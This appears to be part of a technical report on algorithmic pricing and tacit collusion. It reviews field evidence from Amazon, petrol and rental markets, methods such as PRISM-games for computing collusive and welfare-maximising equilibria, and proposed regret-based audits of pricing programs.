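Evidence from Amazon, where many independent merchants often offer the same product, initially suggests that repricing tools, which change prices automatically, lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) compared prices before and after merchants began to use these tools. The merchants' own prices fell by 16.93%, and the market price fell by 9.67%.

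One would expect a tool that undercuts rivals to lower prices. But if every merchant uses such a tool, they all end up with low margins. Repricing companies therefore developed what Musolff calls resetting strategies, which raise the price at regular intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. When a merchant adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both its competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

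A reset can work when a rival's tool automatically follows the price back up. Suppose that in the standard test market B's tool always charges one cent less than A, down to some minimum, and the two have undercut each other to 1.47. If A's tool raises its price to 1.925, B's tool moves to 1.915 as soon as it sees the new price, without anyone at B's company deciding to cooperate. A loses customers only for the short time before B's tool reacts, and then the undercutting begins again from the higher price. If the two sellers' prices fall together at an even pace from 1.925 to 1.473 before the next reset, the average profit index over the cycle is about 0.64 (own arithmetic). With many competitors, at least one is more likely to keep its price low and take the customers, which would explain why resets work in markets with few serious rivals.

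These cycles resemble those in Maskin and Tirole's model, where sellers take turns setting prices, and those that Klein's Q-learners produced. Musolff finds that the data fit a different model better, in which merchants choose among the strategies their software offers and let it set the prices. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, which is a prediction about where such markets may go. Cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even though Musolff looked only at products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

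Companies designed these strategies and sold them to merchants; the agents did not learn them by trial and error, although the title refers to tacit collusion. The study therefore shows that simple rules can raise competitors' prices without an agreement between the merchants. This is evidence that commitment and predictable reactions can produce high prices, more than it is evidence of learned retaliation.

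Fisher (2025) concludes more broadly from the field evidence that the lower prices from pricing algorithms are short-lived and give way to higher ones. This holds for the small Amazon markets with resets, but those markets are rare, so the conclusion probably doesn't describe the platform as a whole. Fisher also argues that no pricing tool could be profitable if it lowered prices in all demand conditions. But a tool can make money for its owner by undercutting a high-priced rival, at least until the rival buys one too.

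*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers that choose both prices and advertising. In slides on this work, Zhao reports that algorithmic pricing can even help consumers when they compare only a few products, and that data from Amazon support this. One reason may be that sellers who compete less for advertising space have lower costs to pass on. The evidence is indirect because Zhao inferred the use of algorithms from correlations between prices, which can also arise from a cost that all the sellers share.

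### Sellers that react at different speeds or see different data

The model of fast and slow sellers in the section on commitment grew out of data on five large online retailers. In an early version of the paper, MacKay and Brown report that two of the retailers could change their prices once a week, one once a day and two every hour. Retailers with faster technology reacted quickly to price changes by slower rivals, and the working paper *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* links the price differences between retailers to these differences in technology.

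These facts support the model's assumptions, but they do not measure what prices would have been if all five had repriced at the same speed. Lee cites the paper as showing that unequal adoption of faster pricing technology raises prices for all sellers, but that conclusion comes from the model. In the published abstract, Brown and MacKay say only that simple pricing algorithms *can* raise prices in a competitive equilibrium.

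*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence for commitment. It examines petrol prices before and after companies settled an antitrust case about sharing price data. Before the settlement, the competing firms all received detailed, frequent data on one another's prices. Afterwards, one firm lost access while the others kept theirs. Price competition weakened and margins rose.

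This is surprising at first, because the firm without the data could no longer detect and punish price cuts as quickly. Byrne and colleagues explain that lacking the data committed the firm to holding its price steady for a time, since it could not respond right away to a rival's cut it had not seen. The better-informed firms set their prices accordingly.

Because a legal settlement caused the change in data access, selection is less of a concern here than in a comparison between firms that chose to buy software and firms that did not. But the comparison concerns information, not the adoption of learning algorithms. It also complicates the case for withholding price data as a remedy. Keppo and colleagues found that language models charged less when one of them could not see its rival's prices, whereas in this petrol market a similar loss of information raised margins. The language models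 had already been pricing close to the monopoly level, so losing the ability to respond could only make those prices harder to sustain. Where sellers start closer to competition, withholding data from one of them may harm buyers.

### Rental housing and shared software

Clark and Ershov report that plaintiffs in more than 20 lawsuits filed in the United States in 2022 and 2023 claimed that software from one company, RealPage, allowed landlords to coordinate on higher rents. If rents did rise, that alone would not show that programs had learned to collude with each other, because when one company recommends rents for several competing buildings, there may be only one agent. That agent can take the effect of each building's rent on the others into account from the start, as a single owner would, and needs no threats to stop them undercutting each other.

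Rents could rise even at buildings that don't use the software, without their owners colluding. Suppose that in the four-seller version of the test market, one program sets prices for two sellers (the clients) to maximise their joint profit, while the other two (the outsiders) each price for themselves. In the one-round equilibrium, the clients charge 1.43 and the outsiders 1.35, compared with 1.33 for everyone under competition. Each client's profit rises from 0.082 to 0.088, and each outsider's rises more, to 0.099 (own arithmetic). The outsiders raise their prices because the clients charge more.

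Sharing software need not lead to this outcome. A provider could run a separate copy for each client, give it only that client's data and have it maximise only that client's profit. The copies would then be independent agents in the sense used here, although their shared design might still make them react alike. A researcher can't tell these cases apart from rents alone, without knowing what data the program pools and whose profit it maximises. The CMA similarly distinguishes hub-and-spoke collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a shared provider, from autonomous systems that might learn to coordinate by themselves.

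### What the studies can distinguish

The table compares the studies. Its last column lists mechanisms that could have produced the observed prices, whether or not the researchers favour them.

| Market and study | Design | Effect | Mechanisms consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol, Assad and colleagues | Inferred adoption, with brand adoption as instrument | Margins up almost 40% where all local stations adopt | Learned retaliation, programmed price matching, learning errors, shared software |
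| Amazon merchants, Musolff | Prices before and after adoption | Market prices down 9.67% after repricing begins, up 11.4% after resets in small markets | Undercutting at first, then designed price leadership |
| Five online retailers, Brown and MacKay | Description of repricing speeds and reactions | No direct estimate of the rise in prices | Commitment by slower sellers |
| Petrol after a settlement, Byrne and colleagues | Natural experiment | Higher margins | Commitment by the firm that lost data |
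| Amazon products, Zhao and Berman | Algorithm use inferred from price correlations | Benefits to consumers who compare few products | Less competition for advertising, shared costs |

None of these studies has isolated tacit collusion by independently learning agents. Assad and colleagues come closest, because the effect they find appears only when every competitor adopts the software, arrives after a delay and coincides with quicker responses to price cuts. To show that such collusion caused the effect, they would have to know which program each station used, show that competing stations' programs worked separately, and find that the response to price cuts emerged through learning. Price data cannot establish the first two facts, and the natural source for the third would be a record of how the software changed over time.

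Researchers differ on how much has been shown. Lee calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice substantial. The CMA cites only the German petrol study and Musolff's as real-world support for concern about algorithmic collusion, and sees no overall consensus in the field. These assessments are compatible if the price effect is separated from its cause. There is reasonable evidence that pricing software has raised prices in some concentrated markets, but very little on whether the software learned to do so. The German results also provide little evidence about language models, because the price data in the 2021 version end in December 2018, before any firm could have used one to set prices.

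## Computing equilibria to find collusive or welfare-maximising outcomes

Researchers cannot see sellers' programs in real markets, so the prices have several possible explanations. Price data do not show whether each seller's strategy is a best reply to its rival's, or which equilibria the market allows, but an analyst who has copies of the programs or a good model of the market can calculate both.

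### Freezing the rival's strategy

The simplest calculation takes one pair of learned strategies and measures how much either seller could still gain. Suppose A and B have stopped learning in the two-price market, and each one's price depends only on the last round's prices. B's frozen strategy $x_B$ is then just a part of A's environment, so A faces a Markov decision process, which the analyst can solve exactly:

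$$V_A^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[\pi_A(a, x_B(s)) + \delta\, V_A^*(s')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the last round's pair of prices, $a$ is A's new price and $s'$ is the new pair. A's possible gain is $V_A^*(s)$ minus what A's own strategy earns from $s$. The analyst then holds A's strategy fixed and repeats the calculation for B. Calvano and colleagues applied this check to their Q-learners.

The table applies it to five pairs of strategies at a discount factor of 0.95, starting just after both sellers priced high. For comparison, keeping both prices high forever is worth 6.75 to each seller (own arithmetic).

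| Strategies | Profit index | A's possible gain | B's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always price low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both use the one-round punishment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both play tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always price high | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| A always prices high, B uses the one-round punishment | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

The first two pairs both pass, although one is perfectly competitive and the other perfectly collusive. A gain of zero shows only that the strategies form an equilibrium. To call the equilibrium collusive, the analyst also needs a high profit index and a strategy that responds to price cuts.

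The fourth pair has the same prices as the second but fails the check, because each seller could earn 9% more by undercutting a rival that never reacts. A learning error produces this kind of failure. The fifth pair fails only for B, so the analyst must test both sellers, as with forced price cuts.

Tit-for-tat passes the check if both sellers have just priced high, but fails if both have just priced low. In that case tit-for-tat keeps prices low forever, and either seller could gain 2.07 by pricing high and waiting for the other to copy it (own arithmetic). Repeating the check from every state shows whether a Nash equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

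Freezing a strategy also stops any further learning. In the earlier example of one-sided commitment, A could raise its profit 7% by undercutting a frozen copy of B's program, but the real program would respond and the gain would not last. The check is therefore most informative about programs that have finished learning.

For two Q-learners with fifteen prices, the calculation covers 225 states and takes little time. It is much harder for language models. An agent that reads the last 100 rounds of a two-price market could face $4^{100}$ different histories, or about $10^{60}$, so an exact solution is infeasible unless the agent's behaviour depends on far fewer features of the past. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes verifying controllers that come from multi-agent reinforcement learning as a natural direction, and names continuous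 state spaces as one of the obstacles.

### How PRISM-games solves a stochastic game

The best-response check must start from a pair of strategies, but PRISM-games, a program by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Gabriel Santos, needs only a model of the game to compute equilibrium strategies. It extends PRISM, a tool for probabilistic model checking, which explores every state of a model with random events to decide whether a formally stated property holds.

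The user describes the game as a set of modules, one or more per player. Each module contains commands and finite-valued variables. A command specifies when the player may take an action and how the variables then change, possibly at random. For the two-price market, each seller's module needs one variable for its last price and two commands, one per price. Two reward structures record the profits. The tool's reward properties add up profits without discounting, so a 5% chance that the market closes after each round can replace a discount factor of 0.95.

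The user then writes the question in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

$$\langle\langle A : B \rangle\rangle(\mathrm{NE},\mathrm{SW})_{\max=?}\left(\mathrm{R}^{\pi_A}[\mathrm{F}\ \mathit{closed}] + \mathrm{R}^{\pi_B}[\mathrm{F}\ \mathit{closed}]\right)$$

This formula gives the highest combined profit that A and B can expect by the time the market closes in a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, where each pursues its own profit. NE stands for Nash equilibrium, and SW for social welfare, which here is the sum of the two expected profits. R is an expected reward, and F means "until eventually".

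The colon makes A and B separate players. If the user replaces it with a comma and asks for the highest joint profit, the tool treats the two sellers as one coalition and returns the cartel profit, which is 13.50 in this example (own arithmetic).

Small changes to agents' objectives can change whether they cooperate in equilibrium. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) models two users of a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. Simultaneous transmissions may fail. If each user wants its message to get through, then in the best equilibria one waits for the other and both succeed, but if each wants to be among the first to succeed, both transmit at once.

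To answer such questions, PRISM-games works backwards. It starts with a value for each player in each state, usually zero. On pass $k$, it builds a one-round game in every state $s$, in which joint action $a$ gives player $i$

$$Z_i(a) = r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i^{k-1}(s')$$

On each pass, the algorithm finds the best equilibrium of the one-round game and records each player's payoff as $v_i^k(s)$. If the property covers a fixed number of rounds, this is backward induction and the result is exact. Otherwise, it is value iteration, which continues until the values almost stop changing.

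In the two-price market, the first pass solves the profit table, where both sellers price low and earn 0.223 each. The second pass adds 0.95 × 0.223 to every cell, which doesn't change either seller's incentives, so both price low again, for a value of 0.435 each. With further passes, the values rise towards 4.46 per seller, or 8.92 in total (own arithmetic).

The tool's method for solving each one-round game depends on the players' goals and how many players there are. If their goals are directly opposed, a small linear programme is enough. To find Nash equilibria for two players with separate goals, Kwiatkowska and colleagues translate the equilibrium conditions into logical and arithmetic constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. With three or more players, the tool checks each support in turn. A support specifies which actions each player uses with positive probability, and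 the number of supports grows very quickly.

### Choosing among equilibria, with and without a shared signal

A one-round game may have several equilibria, so the tool needs a rule for choosing one. It can choose a social-welfare equilibrium, which has the highest total payoff, or a social-fairness equilibrium, which has the smallest difference between the highest and lowest players' payoffs. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fairness rule and correlated equilibria to formal verification. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a randomly drawn recommendation about what to do, and nobody gains by ignoring it.

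Their main example is the intersection with three cars mentioned earlier. Cars 1 and 3 can cross together, but car 2's path crosses both of theirs. A car that proceeds safely receives 5 and a car that yields receives −5, but if all three yield, each receives −10. In a collision, the car with the right of way receives −100 and the one that should have yielded receives −1,000. The sums in the table are this report's own calculations.

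| Equilibrium | Behaviour | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare, with or without a signal | Car 2 yields, cars 1 and 3 proceed | 5, −5, 5 | 5 |
| Fairest Nash equilibrium | Car 1 always yields, car 2 yields 86% of the time and car 3 99% | −9.3, −9.9, −9.3 | −28.5 |
| Fairest correlated equilibrium | A fair coin decides whether car 2 proceeds or the other two do | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Without a signal, the cars can achieve near-equality only by almost always waiting for one another. With a shared coin flip as the signal, they can take turns, like drivers at a traffic light. No car can gain by disobeying alone, because each side of the coin prescribes a Nash equilibrium.

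A signal can also raise the sum of payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make car 2 reckless by changing one payoff, so that it loses only 4.5 when all three cars proceed. Car 2 then no longer yields to the other two, and in the best Nash equilibrium it proceeds while they wait, for a sum of −5. They report that the best correlated equilibrium still has car 2 yield. Car 2 would not obey a signal that always had it yield while the others proceed, because it would lose 5 by yielding and only 4.5 by proceeding. But if the signal also tells car 1 to yield about once in 2,000 times, car 2 obeys, because by proceeding it would risk a collision in which it loses 1,000. An even rarer recommendation gives car 1 a reason to obey as well. The sum is then almost 5 (own derivation).

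Finding the best correlated equilibrium of a one-round game is a linear programme. Its unknowns are the probabilities $p$ of the joint actions, and for every player $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$ they must satisfy

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] p(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge 0$$

This means that a player told to choose $a_i$ cannot gain on average by choosing $a_i'$. In one round of the two-price market, the condition for a seller told to price high is

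$$(0.337 - 0.368)\,p_{HH} + (0.118 - 0.223)\,p_{HL} \ge 0$$

where $p_{HH}$ is the probability that both are told to price high and $p_{HL}$ the probability that only this seller is. Both brackets are negative, so both probabilities must be zero. No signal, however clever, can produce high prices in a single round if the low price is always more profitable (own derivation).

Correlated equilibria are also much faster to compute. In one-round games with three players and four actions each, Kwiatkowska and colleagues needed up to 598.5 seconds to find the best Nash equilibrium and about 0.08 seconds to find the best correlated one. A game with eight players and three actions each has 5.8 million supports. The Nash calculation for it did not finish within 30 minutes, while the correlated one took 22.8 seconds.

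The next table gives their times in seconds for some stochastic games, with a dash where they list no time. ALOHA is a protocol in which users of a shared channel wait for a random period after a failed transmission.

| Model | Players | States | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| Power control | 2 | 32,812 | 564.5 | 177.9 | – |
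| Investors | 2 | 71,731 | – | 47.5 | 2,401.9 |
| ALOHA | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 | – |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 | 35.3 | – |
| ALOHA | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,936.8 | Over 2 hours |

Fair equilibria take longer to compute because the fairness conditions include clauses such as "if this player has the highest payoff", which a linear programme cannot express directly. Choosing a fair equilibrium may leave the players only slightly worse off overall, though. In the ALOHA model, users under the welfare rule take turns in a fixed order, so the last one waits longest. Under the fairest correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks the next sender, and all users have the same expected wait. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the total waiting time under the two rules differs by less than 2%.

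The usual pricing experiments are small by these standards. Two sellers with fifteen prices and a one-round memory give 225 states and 50,625 transitions, compared with about 5.2 million transitions in the five-player ALOHA model. Three sellers would give 11.4 million transitions and four about 2.6 billion (own arithmetic). For two sellers, the main obstacles to using PRISM-games to look for collusion are what the tool counts as welfare and how it treats threats, rather than computing time.

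### Whose welfare the sum includes

"Social welfare" here means the sum of the players' payoffs. In a pricing model the players are usually the sellers, and the outcome that maximises their total profit is a cartel.

With logit demand, economists can measure what buyers gain from the market in the same units as profit:

$$\text{buyers' surplus} = \mu \ln\left(1 + \sum_{j} e^{(a - p_j)/\mu}\right)$$

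If the price of product $j$ rises slightly, consumer surplus falls by the price increase times the quantity of $j$ sold, which is the extra amount buyers pay. Consumer surplus is zero when no products are on sale. The table applies the formula to the two-price market (own derivation).

| Prices | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |
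| One high, one low | 0.486 | 0.590 | 1.076 |
| Both low | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |

High prices are the best outcome for the sellers but the worst once buyers are counted too. When both prices go from low to high, buyers lose 0.388 and sellers gain 0.229. The remaining 0.159 is lost because some customers stop buying even though they value the product at more than it costs to supply. Low prices are close to the best possible outcome for buyers and sellers combined, since selling at cost would raise their total only to 1.176.

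A modeller can correct this by adding the buyers as a player with no choices, whose payoff is the surplus. The sellers' incentives don't change, so the set of equilibria stays the same, but the welfare rule now selects the low-price equilibrium.

The fairness rule is a poor substitute. Two identical sellers earn equal profits at both the high and the low price, so the rule cannot distinguish a cartel from competition. If the buyers are added as a single player, the cartel would count as the fairer outcome under the rule (own derivation). At high prices each seller receives 0.337 and the buyers 0.327, while at low prices each seller receives 0.223 and the buyers 0.715. This happens only because the rule compares each seller with all the buyers together.

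### Threats that backward calculation misses

The PRISM-games formula above specifies the subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest joint profit. In the two-price market with a 95% chance of another round, permanent retaliation is such an equilibrium and earns the sellers 13.50, as much as a cartel. The published algorithm would arrive at 8.92 and report competitive prices in a market where collusion is possible.

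Value iteration from zero works backward from a last round, as backward induction does, so agents have no reason to react to past prices, even if the state records them. If the one-round game has a single equilibrium and the state records only past actions, value iteration from zero returns that equilibrium (own derivation).

One might try starting from better values. Suppose the analyst gives the algorithm the values of the one-round punishment strategy, which are 6.64 after an undercut and 6.75 in the other states. The one-round game on the next pass is then the same in every state:

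| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 6.75, 6.75 | 6.42, 6.67 |
| **A prices low** | 6.67, 6.42 | 6.64, 6.64 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither seller randomises, one where both price high and one where both price low. To sustain collusion, the sellers must price high after cooperation and low after an undercut. The welfare rule picks the high-price equilibrium in every state, even after an undercut, because it is better for the sellers at that moment. This removes the punishment that made high prices possible, and all four states now have a value of 6.75. On the next pass, undercutting is worth 6.78, more than 6.75, so both sellers price low and the values fall towards 4.46 (own derivation).

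Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge the underlying restrictions, though they do not discuss pricing. Their 2018 paper considers only subgame-perfect equilibria because the algorithm relies on backward induction, and their 2022 overview describes the equilibria the tool finds as only locally optimal. The overview also covers a newer method for games in which agents perceive their surroundings through neural networks. That method finds equilibria that are optimal over the whole horizon, so a bad equilibrium in later rounds could serve as a punishment. But the method requires a fixed number of rounds, and when the last round is known, the two-price market has no bad equilibrium that could serve this purpose.

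A competitive result from PRISM-games is therefore not evidence that collusion is impossible. The tool is better suited to games in which the state changes what players can earn. It is also better suited to computing the benchmarks for a profit index, because it gives both the cartel's profit and the profit without threats. An analyst can find equilibria that depend on threats by listing the strategies and checking each pair, as den Boer and colleagues did for the two-price market.

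### Asking about some or every equilibrium

Another approach does not select an equilibrium at all. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a doctoral thesis, studies two such questions.

The first is the constrained existence problem, which is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium where each player's payoff lies between a lower and an upper bound set for that player. A competition authority could use it to check whether any equilibrium gives each seller at least 90% of the profit it would earn in a cartel.

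The second question, rational verification, is whether a desired property holds for every rational response to one player's fixed strategy. A response is rational if the other players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, or a subgame-perfect one, among themselves. Brice shows that rational verification is equivalent to checking whether every equilibrium of a suitably modified game gives a certain player more than a threshold. Some papers also use "rational verification" for the first question. EVE, another tool, can check whether a temporal property holds in some or in all Nash equilibria, but only for games without random events.

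Earlier results imply that some but not all equilibria have high prices in the two-price market with patient sellers. Asking the two questions about the market as a whole adds little to the folk theorem.

Rational verification says more when one seller's program is known. With only two sellers, the rational responses to A's program are simply B's best replies, so the best-response calculation can answer the question. At a discount factor of 0.95, starting after both priced high, three programs for A give these results (own derivation):

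- If A always prices low, B's best reply is to price low, and buyers receive a surplus of 0.715 per round.
- If A always prices high, B's best reply is to undercut it, and buyers receive 0.590.
- If A uses the one-round punishment, B's best reply is to price high, and buyers receive 0.327.

The program that punishes is worse for buyers than the one that never lowers its price. An auditor who looked only at A's prices would miss this, because A charges the high price in both cases. The result assumes that B finds its best reply, which a learning program may not do.

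How hard the general questions are depends on how the players value the future. If each player cares about its long-run average payoff, constrained existence for subgame-perfect equilibria is NP-complete. A suitable certificate makes a "yes" answer quick to check, but no known method always finds the answer quickly. Rational verification is coNP-complete for both kinds of equilibrium, so its "no" answers have short certificates.

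Discounted payoffs, the usual assumption in pricing theory, are less well understood. If no equilibrium satisfies the bounds, a known procedure will eventually confirm this, but if one does, the procedure may run forever. It is unknown whether any procedure can settle the question in every case. Brice proves that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether an infinite sequence made up of two given numbers can have a discounted sum exactly equal to a target, which is a long-standing open problem.

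These results concern games in which players move one at a time and chance plays no role. They fit sellers that take turns setting prices better than sellers that set them simultaneously. If players may randomise and care about expected payoffs, constrained existence is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it for every game. Brice finds that the problem becomes NP-complete if every player is extremely averse to risk or extremely drawn to it, but real sellers presumably lie between those extremes.

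Brice also points out a flaw in the definition of rational verification. If a game has no equilibrium, every statement about all its equilibria is trivially true. Subgame-perfect equilibria can fail to exist when players care about long-run averages. In one of the thesis's examples, a player always receives 0, yet its strategy passes the test for guaranteeing more than 1. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos", because a strategy can pass by leaving the others with no stable response.

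The proposed repair considers responses that are as rational as possible. It finds the smallest margin $\varepsilon$ for which there is a strategy profile where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone after any history, then requires the property to hold for all such profiles. In the example the margin is 1, and the strategy no longer passes. The repaired problem is somewhat harder, but an algorithm can still solve it. Discounted games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the flaw does not affect a pricing model that uses discounting.

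### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these methods assume that the analyst knows the probabilities in the model, such as how likely a customer is to buy at a given price. In practice, someone has to estimate them. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models in which each transition probability is an interval. In the bookshop example, a shop that prices high might sell its copy with a probability between 0.33 and 0.40 instead of exactly 0.365.

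He and Parker treat the uncertainty as a further player, called nature, which chooses the probabilities within the intervals. If two players have directly opposed goals, nature sides with one against the other. If they have separate goals, nature tries to minimise the sum of their payoffs. This turns the uncertain game into an ordinary one. When the players' goals are directly opposed, solving it takes about as long as solving a game with known probabilities.

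When agents have separate goals, He and Parker look for a robust Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium whatever probabilities nature chooses. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each choice of probabilities. Suppose a shop can pay 0.05 for a window display that brings in an extra 0.10 with a probability between 30% and 70%. The shop should buy the display if the probability is 70% but not if it is 30%, so there is no robust equilibrium (own example).

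Uncertainty can also rule out collusion. Suppose the sellers in the two-price market know only that the chance of another round is between 10% and 90%, and have no other reason to discount the future. Permanent retaliation deters undercutting only if that chance is at least 21%, so it is not a robust equilibrium. Pricing low forever is robust because it is an equilibrium at every value in the interval (own derivation). A robust analysis would find only competitive prices, but two sellers who both believed the chance was 80% could still collude.

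The term "worst case" could also mislead a regulator. If only the sellers are players, nature chooses the market conditions that are worst for the sellers' joint profit, which may not be the worst for buyers. He and Parker's method builds on the same solver, so it should also miss equilibria that depend on threats.

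## Testing agents from their behaviour, and what the law requires

A competition authority rarely has a market model that includes every cost and probability. It can more easily obtain records of what a pricing program did, or access to the program itself. Researchers have designed several tests that need only the records or only access to the program, but competition law does not yet treat a failed test as an offence.

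### Auditing records instead of code

Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing programs, which authorities would identify by reading their code or by feeding them invented market data. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that the code of a neural network reveals little about how it will behave, and that no set of trial inputs covers everything a program will meet in a real market. A program might also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The paper proposes auditing records that the program keeps while it sets real prices.

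Under one proposed standard, a seller does not collude if, given its rivals' prices, it charges roughly the most profitable price in each round. Swap regret measures departures from this standard as the extra profit the seller would have earned by replacing each price with its best substitute. A seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and an auditor needs only that seller's records to test this.

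The standard allows sellers' prices to move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because demand is higher. But a seller that reveals useful information through its prices must use that information competitively.

Ordinary regret, which compares a seller's profit with that of the best single price, misses some failures to maximise profit that swap regret detects. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. Instead, the second always charges 0.66, while the first charges 0.30 to customers it can recognise as having low valuations and 0.66 to everyone else. No single price would earn the first seller more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it has swap regret, because it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66.

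### How the audit works

In every round, the program records the probability with which it chose each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The auditor must then estimate what the other prices would have sold. If the program charged price $p_t$ with probability $\pi_t(p_t)$ and sold $x_t$, the estimate for round $t$ is

$$\tilde{x}_t(p) = \begin{cases} x_t/\pi_t(p_t) & \text{if } p = p_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

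A single estimate is very inaccurate, but the errors average out over many rounds. Suppose that in the two-price market A charges the high price with 95% probability and tests the low price with 5% probability, while B always charges the high price. When A charges the low price, it sells 0.778, and the auditor records 0.778/0.05, or 15.6, for that price. In all other rounds, the auditor records zero for it. Over many rounds, these records average 0.778, which is what A sells when it charges the low price.

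The auditor also needs A's cost, which A may not disclose. It therefore calculates A's regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result, which gives A the benefit of the doubt. A passes if

$$\text{lowest estimated regret} + \text{margin of error} \le 2r$$

where $r$ is the regret that the authority is willing to tolerate. The margin of error grows when the seller rarely tests some prices, so a seller cannot pass by producing too little evidence.

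In the example, A earns 0.337 at the high price and would earn 0.368 at the low one. Replacing the high price with the low one would earn A 0.030 more in 95% of rounds, so its swap regret is 0.029. If the authority knows that A's cost is 1 and sets $r$ at 0.01, A fails. If it considers any cost up to 1.05 plausible, the lowest regret across those costs drops to 0.009, and A can pass with enough data. At a cost of 1.07 or more, the high price would be A's better choice. The test is stricter when A has more prices to choose from. If A could charge any price, only a cost of about 1.53 would justify a price of 1.925 (own arithmetic).

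Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar{p}$ the highest price, $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability with which the seller tests any price, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. In the example, with $\alpha$ at 5%, the required number of rounds is about 660 million, or 21 years at one price per second. If the seller spreads the same amount of exploration over twice as many prices, the requirement grows about sixteenfold. With fifteen prices, each tested once in 300 rounds, the requirement is about 14 trillion rounds.

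These figures are worst-case guarantees. An ordinary standard-error calculation suggests that about 130,000 rounds would be enough for A to fail the audit in the example (own arithmetic). Even so, the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales better than petrol stations that reprice once an hour.

A well-designed program can comply with little change to its pricing, by choosing a random price in a small share of rounds and pricing as usual in the rest. Testing each of fifteen prices once in 300 rounds takes 5% of the rounds.

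### A more lenient version, and how to pass it while overcharging

The first version requires sellers to try every price. Some sellers have good reasons not to, such as a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales the records allow. These are the estimated sales at the nearest lower price the seller did charge or, if there is none, a sale to every customer. For the shop, this adds at most one cent of possible regret per customer. They prove that any more lenient audit would not reliably fail sellers with persistent regret.

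The new rule can still fail a seller that prices competitively when the gaps between prices are large. Suppose both sellers always charge the low, competitive price and A never tests the high one. The auditor assumes that A would sell as much at the high price as at the low one and earn 0.436 instead of 0.223. A would then fail whatever cost the auditor assumed (own arithmetic).

Uncertainty about costs creates the opposite problem, because a seller charging above the competitive price can pass the test. Hartline and colleagues simulated two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and nineteen possible prices, for a million rounds. In most runs, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, it would fail if the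 auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. It could pass without having lied about its cost, since its program had used the correct one.

Their remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. An authority could also require companies that supply pricing software to record the costs their clients enter.

The audit can also fail sellers that do not collude. A program that optimises badly has high regret even if it prices too low. The bookshop with one copy of a rare book would also fail, unless the auditor counted the value of keeping the copy for later as a cost. Hartline and colleagues accept that programs that optimise badly will fail, because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has little legitimate reason to use a bad one.

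### Retraining one agent

Another way to test an agent is to change its situation. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), a preliminary paper, begins by showing why a ban on observing rivals' prices might not be enough. Courthoud placed two Q-learners in a more competitive version of the standard market, with five possible prices, and let each remember only its own last price. Across 100 simulations, average prices ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive level.

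When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the other did not react, because it could not see the cut. But the agent that had cut its price had learned to punish itself. It lowered its price further in the next round, earned less for a few rounds and then returned to the high price.

This persists because the agent rarely explores two rounds in a row. Late in training, it tries a price cut once and then returns to its usual rule, which sets an even lower and less profitable price after a cut. It therefore attributes the loss to the original cut. To learn that the first cut was profitable and the second unnecessary, it would have to explore in both rounds.

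Courthoud notes that this fits Harrington's definition of collusion but calls the classification debatable. It is closer to a learning error, because the agent faces no threat of punishment from its rival and could profit by repeatedly undercutting it.

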